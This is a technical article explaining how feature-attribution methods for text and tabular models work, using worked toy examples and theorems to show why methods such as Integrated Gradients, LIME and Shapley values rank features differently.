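# Choosing among feature-attribution methods for each input: why they disagree and what has been proposed

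## What attribution methods compute and how their output is judged

A feature-attribution method explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the prediction. Developers use the scores to find out why a model went wrong, and people who act on a model's output use them to check that output. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from content moderation in which a model removes a post as misinformation, the user appeals, and a moderator has to work out which part of the post caused the removal. Researchers first developed several of these methods for image classifiers, where the features are pixels, and later applied them to text.

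### One review and its scores

A text classifier given the film review "The film is not bad" splits it into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding, passes the vectors through its layers, and outputs a probability for each class. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.80, a feature attribution for that prediction is a list of five numbers, one per token.

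Suppose also that the probability of "positive" falls to 0.04 without "not", to 0.40 without "bad", and to 0.50 without either word. These four probabilities are enough to show how some of the methods differ.

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$. If a method produces signed scores, a positive score means that the token pushed the model towards the predicted class.

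### Gradient-based methods

The plain gradient measures how much the output would change if the embedding of a token changed very slightly. An embedding has many dimensions, so the gradient for one token is itself a vector, and a common way to reduce it to a single score is to take its length:

$$\phi_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

A length has no sign, so this version cannot separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it. Gradient times input keeps the sign by multiplying the gradient by the embedding, dimension by dimension, and adding up the products:

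$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

Both scores depend on the slope of the model at one point, and the slope can be zero there even though the feature mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for an output that it raised from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of features, to the actual input:

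$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores come close to the required total and adding points if they do not. For text, they use a baseline of all-zero embeddings. No real sentence has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, so zero is a reasonable way to represent an unimportant word. Neely and colleagues instead use the padding token, which fills short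 texts out to a standard length.

SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the gradient of an image classifier can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They add random noise to the input $m$ times and average the gradients:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

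On images, they saw little change beyond 50 copies. For text, the noise is added to the embeddings, and the average must again be reduced to one number per token. Descriptions of SmoothGrad differ on whether to average the signed gradients or their absolute values. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as averaging absolute values. Signed gradients can cancel when averaged, so two programs called SmoothGrad can rank the same words differently.

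DeepLIFT works backwards through the network as a gradient computation does, but with finite differences in place of slopes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the model on a reference input, their term for a baseline, and record how far each neuron's activation on the real input departs from its activation on the reference. For a neuron with one input $u$ and one output $y$, their Rescale rule sets a multiplier $m = \Delta y / \Delta u$. Multipliers combine from layer to layer much as derivatives do under the chain rule, and the score of a token is its overall multiplier times its own departure from the reference:

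$$\phi_i = m_i \cdot (x_i - x'_i), \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

In the one-variable example the multiplier is ½ and the score is again 1.

### Perturbation-based methods

Leave-one-out, which work on images usually calls occlusion, deletes or replaces one token at a time and records the fall in the output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

For the review, "not" scores 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76 and "bad" scores 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The user chooses what replaces the missing word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, use the model's marker for unknown words.

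LIME removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, draw random subsets of the words in a text, run the classifier on each, and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each word. If $z$ is a vector of ones and zeros recording which words a sample keeps, and $f(z)$ is the output on that sample, the scores are the weights that minimise

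$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Big(f(z) - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is a distance between the sample and the original, the cosine distance for text. Samples that keep most of the words therefore count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words with non-zero weight, so that a person can take in the result.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are tokens. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, and let $N$ be the full set:

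$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when token $i$ is added, with the tokens added in random order. To shorten the arithmetic, this example keeps "The film is" in place and adds only "not" and "bad". Adding "bad" first changes the probability from 0.50 to 0.04 (−0.46), and adding it after "not" changes the probability from 0.40 to 0.80 (+0.40). The Shapley value of "bad" is the mean of these two changes, −0.03, and the same calculation gives 0.33 for "not". From the same four probabilities, "bad" clearly supports the positive verdict under leave-one-out but counts slightly against it under the Shapley value.

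An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of tokens, which for an 18-word sentence means 262,144 runs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed KernelSHAP as a cheaper route. It fits a linear model to randomly masked inputs as LIME does, adds a constant term, requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output on the full text and on the empty one, and weights a mask that keeps $|z|$ of the $n$ tokens by

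$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

With five tokens, a mask that keeps one or four has a weight of 1/5, and a mask that keeps two or three has a weight of 1/15. Almost empty texts count as much as almost complete ones, unlike in LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every mask. With a sample of masks, it returns an estimate. The user still has to decide what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the model's output over the values that the missing features might take given the ones present, but practical versions often substitute a fixed baseline.

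### Attention-based methods

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, updates the vector at each position in each layer by taking a weighted sum over all positions. The weights are the attention weights. Each layer has several sets of them, called heads. Many classifiers also place a special classification token in the text and base the prediction on its final vector. Raw attention simply reads off how much weight that token gives to each position in the last layer $L$, averaged over the heads:

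$$\phi_i = \bar{A}^{(L)}_{c,i}$$

where $c$ is the position of the classification token. By the last layer, however, the vector at the position of "not" has absorbed information from every other word, so weight on that position is not quite weight on the word. Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They mix each layer's averaged attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, because a transformer layer also passes its input straight through to its output, and then multiply the layers together:

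$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \phi_i = \big(\hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}\big)_{c,i}$$

The product sums the contributions of every path by which information could pass from token $i$ to the classification token, assuming that tokens mix linearly and in proportion to attention. Abnar and Zuidema developed it for encoders, where every token can attend to every other. They warn that in models where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, it favours early tokens unless corrected.

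Attention weights are never negative, so neither score can mark a word as evidence against the prediction. Rollout also does not depend on the class in question, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so it returns the same list for "positive" as for "negative".

### Access and cost

Perturbation-based methods only require sending text to a model and reading the probabilities it returns. The other methods require access to the model's internals.

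| Method | Access needed | Rough cost for one text of $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient; gradient times input | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations, more for some models |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | One gradient computation per noisy copy, often about 50 |
| DeepLIFT | All activations, and a rule for each type of layer | One backward pass, plus a forward pass on the reference |
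| Leave-one-out | Outputs only | $n + 1$ runs |
| LIME | Outputs only | One run per sample; Neely and colleagues use 1,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only | $2^n$ runs |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | One run per sampled mask, with a fixed baseline |
| Raw attention | Attention weights | One forward pass |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | One forward pass and some matrix products |

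Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that most of these methods, though not DeepLIFT, are local linear approximations of the model, so the methods are more alike than their formulas look.

### From scores to a rationale

Readers seldom want a score for every word, so the usual practice is to present only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, called the rationale, as the reason for the prediction. With $k = 2$, a method that scores "not" and "bad" highest yields the rationale "not bad". Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, also consider rationales of $k$ consecutive words. Their standard length for film reviews is 20% of the text, which would be three or four words in a sentence of average length. Keeping only the top tokens discards the sizes of the scores, so two methods with quite different scores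 can produce the same rationale, and a small change in scores near the cutoff can produce a different one.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing ground truth

A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it makes sense to a person. It can have one property without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a collection of newsgroup messages, sorted into "Christianity" and "Atheism", in which the header word "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A classifier trained on these messages can do well by relying on that word. If it did, a rationale consisting of "Posting" would be faithful but implausible, while one that picked out theological vocabulary would be plausible but mislead the reader about the model.

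Measuring faithfulness directly requires the correct attribution for the input, called the ground truth. A linear model nearly provides one. If its output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, we can naturally say that feature $i$ contributed $w_i x_i$. The output of a trained neural network has no such obvious division into contributions from each feature. In the example review, "bad" lowers the probability when "not" is absent and raises it when "not" is present, but a single score has to represent both effects. Human annotators can mark the words that would convince them, but those marks can be used to judge only plausibility.

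A developer also can't judge a method just by looking at its output. If it ranks "film" first, the method may have failed, or the model may really rely on that word. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty method from a faulty model, or either of these from side effects of altering the data.

### Measures that do without a correct answer

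Researchers fall back on tests of the model's behaviour, most often removal tests. Write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $R$ for the rationale and $x_{\setminus R}$ for the text without it. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted class when the rationale goes, and sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale stays:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\setminus R})$$

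$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid R)$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the words in the rationale. The rationale "not bad" has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, while the single word "not" has a comprehensiveness of 0.76, so a longer rationale can score worse than part of itself. Sufficiency should be low, which means the rationale alone was nearly enough to produce the same prediction. If the model gives the text "not bad" on its own a probability of 0.75, the sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05.

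Some papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better. Chrysostomou and Aletras subtract the fall from 1, counting any negative fall as zero, so the same rationale scores 0.95. They then rescale this score against that of an all-zero input. A reader has to check which way the scale runs before comparing numbers across papers.

Infidelity tests the scores themselves, with no cut at $k$. Sarpong and Commey give it as

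$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the input and $\phi$ is the list of scores. The first term is the change in output that the scores predict, the second is the change that occurs, and lower is better. Much depends on which perturbations the evaluator draws. Code each word of the review as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and delete either "not" or "bad", one at a time. The leave-one-out scores predict both changes perfectly and have an infidelity of 0, against about 0.18 for the Shapley values. Add the deletion of both words as an equally likely third case, and leave-one-out rises to about 0.25 while the Shapley values drop to about 0.12. The better method under one choice of perturbations is the worse one under the other.

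A developer who runs LIME, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout on this review may get three different orderings of the same five words, all computed correctly from the same model. There is no known correct ordering to compare them with. The developer still has to decide which ordering to show, and whether the method that seems right for this review should also be used on the next.

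## Mathematical reasons why the methods rank features differently

Two methods can put the same words in opposite orders without either having gone wrong, and a model with three inputs is enough to show it. Suppose a review contains "excellent" and "superb", which say the same thing, and the weaker word "decent". Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the three words, each 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the model's score for the positive class be

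$$f(a,b,c) = \min(1,\, a+b) + 0.3c$$

This is a raw score, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. Either strong word alone raises the score by 1, and adding the other has no further effect. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where $f = 1.3$, and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), where $f = 0$.

### One model, two rankings

The gradient depends only on how the function behaves near the input. Here $a + b = 2$, and the minimum stops rising once the sum reaches 1, so a tiny change to $a$ or $b$ has no effect. The slope for $c$ is 0.3, so the scores are (0, 0, 0.3). Gradient times input gives the same scores because every input value is 1.

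Leave-one-out produces the same list by a different calculation. Removing "excellent" leaves the score unchanged at min(1, 0 + 1) + 0.3 = 1.3, and so does removing "superb". Removing "decent" lowers the score by 0.3, to 1.

Integrated Gradients starts from the baseline. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the input, $a + b = 2\alpha$, so the slope for $a$ is 1 until the halfway point and 0 afterwards:

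$$\phi_a = (1-0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\, d\alpha\right) = 0.5$$

By symmetry $b$ also scores 0.5, and $c$ scores 0.3. The Shapley values are the same, because "excellent" adds 1 if it enters before "superb" and 0 if after, each in half of the orderings, and "decent" always adds 0.3.

| Method | "excellent" | "superb" | "decent" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
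| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

LIME can produce either ranking, depending on the width $\sigma$ of its kernel. To keep the calculation short, replace the usual cosine distance with the Euclidean distance between the full and the masked list of ones and zeros, so that $D^2$ is simply the number of removed words. Fit a constant term and put no cap on the number of words. Each removed word then multiplies the weight of a sample by $q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, which amounts to removing every word independently with probability $q/(1+q)$. Adding "excellent" raises the output by 1 when "superb" is absent and by 0 when it is present, so its coefficient is the probability that "superb" is absent:

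$$\phi_a = \phi_b = \frac{q}{1+q} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1/\sigma^2}}, \qquad \phi_c = 0.3$$

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | "excellent" and "superb", each | "decent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 1.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

A narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to samples that keep almost every word, so the result approaches leave-one-out. As the kernel widens, the result approaches the Shapley values, and the ranking reverses near $\sigma = 1.09$. SmoothGrad's ranking similarly depends on its noise level. Its score for "excellent" is the probability that the added noise pushes $a + b$ below 1, which is about 0.0002 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 0.24 for a standard deviation of 1. This score overtakes the one for "decent" at a standard deviation near 1.35, so two people who use the same method with different settings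 can disagree as much as people who use different methods.

The reversal depends on the ceiling that the two strong words share. If the model were a sum with a separate term for each word, leave-one-out, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would return identical scores when given the same baseline, because each word would add the same amount whatever else was present. The gradient could still differ, because the model's response to a single feature can flatten out, as in the one-variable example in the previous section. The other four methods disagree because of interactions, which are joint effects that differ from the sum of the separate effects. A proof discussed later traces disagreement to interactions between groups of features.

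### Eight methods as local linear approximations

The previous section mentioned that most attribution methods approximate the model with a linear one near the input. Han and colleagues make this precise. Let $g$ be a linear model, let $\xi$ be a random perturbation that turns the input $x$ into a neighbour $x_\xi$, and let $Z$ be the distribution from which $\xi$ comes. An explanation is then the linear model that minimises

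$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ at the neighbour. The weights of the best $g$ are the attribution scores. A method is defined by its neighbourhood and its loss, and there are only two losses among the eight methods that fit. Squared error compares the outputs of $f$ and $g$. Gradient matching compares their slopes.

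| Method | Neighbours of the input $x$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | $x$ plus Gaussian noise whose width shrinks to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | $x$ multiplied by a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | $x$ multiplied by a number drawn evenly from just below 1 to 1 | Gradient matching |
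| LIME | $x$ with features removed at random, weighted by LIME's exponential kernel | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | $x$ with features removed at random, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Leave-one-out | $x$ with one random feature removed | Squared error, on the fall in output |

The SmoothGrad row is the easiest to verify. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so gradient matching finds the vector with the smallest mean squared distance to the gradients at all the noisy neighbours. That vector is their average, which is SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients, the perturbation multiplies the input, so by the chain rule every slope is multiplied by $x$. The result is $x$ times the average gradient on the line from zero to $x$, which is the Integrated Gradients formula with an all-zero baseline. As the line shrinks towards its endpoint $x$, the result becomes gradient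 times input.

In the three-word model, a method's ranking of the words depends on whether its neighbourhood includes points below the ceiling, where $a + b < 1$. An infinitesimal neighbourhood of the input contains no such points, and neither do the samples that lack a single word. Integrated Gradients uses a line that lies half below the ceiling. KernelSHAP includes the mask that keeps only "decent", where the score drops by a full point.

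### Why no explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem from this setup. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve against $f$ over all inputs. If $f$ is linear, $d$ is zero. Otherwise, however well any explanation $g^*$ fits the neighbourhood for which a method built it, its largest loss is at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood of the same input.

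The proof uses a straight line from the input being explained to the input where $g^*$ has its largest loss. Sampling along this line defines a neighbourhood that includes the worst input, so the largest loss of $g^*$ in the neighbourhood equals its largest loss anywhere. That loss is at least $d$, the worst loss of the best linear model. The proof needs no assumption about the type of model or input.

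With a suitable constant term, each of the two lists for the three-word model gives a linear model that matches $f$ on some combinations of words. The model $1 + 0.3c$ is exact when at least one strong word remains and wrong by 1 when both are gone. The model $0.5a + 0.5b + 0.3c$ is exact when both strong words are present or both are absent, and wrong by 0.5 when only one is present. Every linear model is wrong by at least 0.25 on at least one of the eight combinations. The choice of evaluation presents the same difficulty. In this example, a removal test ranks a different list first when it deletes two words instead of one.

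The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, which is weaker than its name may suggest. That neighbourhood may extend to inputs that interest nobody, so the theorem is no reason to distrust an explanation in the region for which it was built.

### Choosing a method by what it recovers

Since a method cannot be best everywhere, Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement. If the model happens to be linear, the explanation should return that model, at least for some setting of the noise. They call this model recovery and use it to match methods to types of input:

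- **Continuous inputs:** plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five return each weight multiplied by its input value. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass if the user drops the multiplication by the input, which turns the second of them into the plain gradient.
- **Binary inputs:** LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out pass. Continuous noise has no meaning here.
- **Discrete inputs with more than two values:** none of the eight is suitable, and the user would have to design a new method with suitable noise.

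Removing features is unreliable for continuous inputs even after a similar correction. If the output varies with a feature as a sine wave, and the feature's value falls where the wave crosses zero, removing the feature doesn't change the output, even though the output rises and falls between the baseline and that value.

The rule is questionable because it tests whether an explanation reproduces the function, not whether it divides up one prediction. The five methods that fail on continuous inputs do so because they return weight times value, which is the natural contribution of a feature in a linear model. The rule is also unclear for text, where the embeddings are continuous but the presence of a word is binary. For the three-word model with binary inputs, both leave-one-out and KernelSHAP pass, although they give opposite rankings. Han and colleagues accept that the user still has to choose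 the neighbourhood within one type of input.

They tested the framework on two tabular datasets with continuous features: 2,938 records of life expectancy by country and year from the World Health Organization, and 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. They trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks on each dataset, and explained predictions for 100 random test points. Scores from standard software nearly matched those from the corresponding row of the framework. On the linear models, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, and the methods that multiply or remove features recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs, as the theory requires.

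They then altered features according to each method's ranking and recorded the change in the prediction. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the alteration was Gaussian noise, while LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when features were replaced with zero. As with infidelity in the previous section, which method does best depends largely on the choice of perturbation.

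Unlike in the three-word example, leave-one-out gave scores close to those of KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients on the life-expectancy network, probably because this network was almost linear. Its mean squared error on test data was 8.23 × 10⁻⁵, against 9.80 × 10⁻⁵ for linear regression, which suggests that interactions between features had little effect on its predictions. Agreement on a dataset like this is weak evidence that the methods would agree on a text classifier that has to handle negation.

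### DeepLIFT, unsigned scores and attention

DeepLIFT does not fit the framework because it can score features differently in two networks that compute the same function but are built differently. Its scores therefore cannot be an approximation of the function alone. Han and colleagues exclude layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that passes scores backwards with modified rules, for the same reason. They also exclude gradients without signs, because a non-negative score cannot reproduce a negative weight. This rules out the length of the gradient and versions of SmoothGrad that average absolute values, both of which are common for text.

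They do not discuss attention, which needs a separate explanation. Once the user has fixed the settings of all eight methods, the function $f$ above determines their scores. It does not determine attention weights, because two transformers could compute the same $f$ while attending to different words.

Even within a single model, the attention weights may not be unique. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. When a text has many more tokens than these vectors have dimensions, different weights can produce the same sum. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) shows that, under mild conditions on input length and head size, a head's output does not determine its attention weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that this analysis left out the step in which the model computes the weights from the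 tokens, and shows that the weights are identifiable when the text has no more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. For a head with 64-dimensional value vectors, this result covers reviews of up to 64 tokens.

Another reason attention weights do not score single words is that the vector at each position absorbs information from other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* measured this mixing and found that a token's contribution to the vector at its own position falls steadily with depth, though it usually remains the largest single contribution.

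*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) compares the methods by deriving formulas for the gradient and LIME explanations of an attention-based text classifier. It concludes that both give more insight than the attention weights alone. A disagreement between attention and leave-one-out therefore differs from one between leave-one-out and Shapley values, which both measure changes in the output.

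### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

The no-free-lunch theorem leaves open the possibility that explanations are at least dependable close to the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that for a large group of methods they are not. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
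- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. (The model itself need not be linear.)

Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions.

A user of such a method wants to learn how the output responds when one feature moves within a small range around its current value. The user has two possible behaviours in mind, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and must decide between them from the scores alone. Call the worst-case probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis the specificity, and the worst-case probability of correctly rejecting it the sensitivity. Then for every decision rule

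$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem assumes first that the inputs are continuous and that some of the baseline lies outside the small range. One training example outside it is enough, as is a single all-zero baseline far from the input. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any way of interest inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, meet this second condition at moderate size.

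The proof relies on the model's values outside the range being unconstrained. Suppose a model has one feature, with the value 1, a baseline of 0, and a range from 0.75 to 1.25. A complete method must give this feature the score $f(1) - f(0)$. Suppose one model equals $x - 1$ inside the range and another equals $1 - x$, and a straight line connects each to the value 0 at the baseline. The first model increases at the input and the second decreases, but both equal 0 at $x = 1$ and at $x = 0$, so the feature receives a score of 0 in both. Changing either model's value at the baseline could give the feature any other score without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

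Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to tasks for which people use attributions. In algorithmic recourse, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. In the search for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the output depends on something like a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem does not support that interpretation. The plain gradient, however, reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the changes are small enough.

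A worst-case theorem might have little to do with trained networks, a concern that Bilodeau and colleagues address in two ways. For the simple curves $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a suitable baseline, they prove that the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and used the scores to attempt the recourse and spurious-feature tasks. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

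Their alternative is to query the model directly, which takes many runs but comes with a guarantee. For a model whose slope never exceeds 1, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%, catching over 90% of real dependencies with no false alarms.

Later summaries overstate the theorem's scope. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. But the theorem does not compare methods, and it applies only to those that are complete and linear. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on the three-word model and still mislead about local behaviour, because both give "excellent" a score of 0.5 at a point where a small change to it has no effect. As stated, the theorem also does not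 cover inputs that are only present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features, but only to those with more than a few values. For text, it applies to embeddings but not to deleting whole words.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what the user already knew. Before receiving it, the user knows the prediction and perhaps the type of model, which leaves a set of candidate functions. The explanation removes the candidates that would have received different scores. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. An explanation can therefore remove some candidates and still be uninformative,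 if the remaining ones fit random labels as well as the original set did.

For linear models, the gradient is as informative as possible, because together with the prediction it determines the whole function. If the line can have tiny but steep wiggles, the gradient at one point reflects only the local wiggle and is no longer informative. The gradient is also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. It becomes informative if there are limits on both how steep the functions can be and how fast their slope can change, but limiting steepness alone is not enough.

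Shapley values use much more of the input space, but they are no more informative about complex models. The values at one input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A decision tree of unlimited depth can keep those quantities fixed while fitting any sample elsewhere. Shapley values are therefore uninformative for deep trees, though they are informative when the depth has a known limit and the sample is large enough.

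This definition is demanding. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and each is an arbitrarily deep tree, Shapley values recover exactly how much each feature's contribution to the prediction differs from its average. They still count as uninformative, because they do not restrict what the model does on other inputs. That should concern an auditor who wants to infer how the model treats other people, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to divide up one prediction.

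The definition also explains why Bilodeau and colleagues find the gradient reliable where Günther and colleagues find it uninformative. The gradient is reliable within a small enough region around the input, but that region can be too small to contain any other data point. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose limits on the model's complexity, or guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. With that guarantee, gradients are informative for all differentiable functions of limited steepness. They doubt that current methods without such additions would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which they cite as establishing a right to an explanation.

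### Five hidden choices

These theorems locate the source of disagreement in settings that users seldom state. Sarpong and Commey sort them into five.

The **value function** defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose a model outputs 1 when "New" is present and ignores "York", while in the data the two words always occur together, in half of the texts. If a method draws the missing word independently of the others, the Shapley values for a text with both words are 0.5 for "New" and 0 for "York". If it draws the missing word from texts that match the words still present, "York" implies "New", and each word scores 0.25, even though the model never uses "York".

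Integrated Gradients scores depend on the **baseline**. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of (½, ½), while a baseline of (1, 0) gives (0, 1), because only the second feature differs between that baseline and the input. In the three-word model, using a baseline that already contains "excellent" changes the Integrated Gradients scores from (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) to (0, 0, 0.3), which reverses the ranking.

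The **path** is the route from the baseline to the input. A straight path splits the credit evenly between "excellent" and "superb". A path that introduces "excellent" first gives it a credit of 1 and gives "superb" 0.

The **perturbation distribution** decides which neighbours count and how heavily, as with LIME's kernel width.

In methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, the **conservation rule** specifies which quantity each layer must preserve as it passes scores back to the previous layer.

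The function $x_1 x_2^2$ equals the product above whenever each feature is either 0 or 1, so its Shapley values from a zero baseline are still (½, ½). Integrated Gradients gives (⅓, ⅔) because it also uses values between 0 and 1. In a sentence, those values correspond to embeddings partway between a word and its absence, so the two methods disagree because of the model's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

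### Difference of question or error of estimation

Sarpong and Commey conclude from this list that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, it "reflects the choices, not the model". On this view, most reported disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

Leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree in the three-word model even though every number in the first table is exact. They measure different quantities, so more computation would not make them agree.

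Methods can also rank features differently because one of them has failed to compute its own quantity accurately. With only one point, placed at the input, the sum that approximates Integrated Gradients is gradient times input. For the three-word model, it returns (0, 0, 0.3). With three evenly spaced points ending at the input, it returns (0.33, 0.33, 0.3). The true scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), so one point gives the wrong ranking and three points barely give the right one. Adding up the scores reveals the error, because they should total 1.3 but total 0.3 with one point and 0.97 with three.

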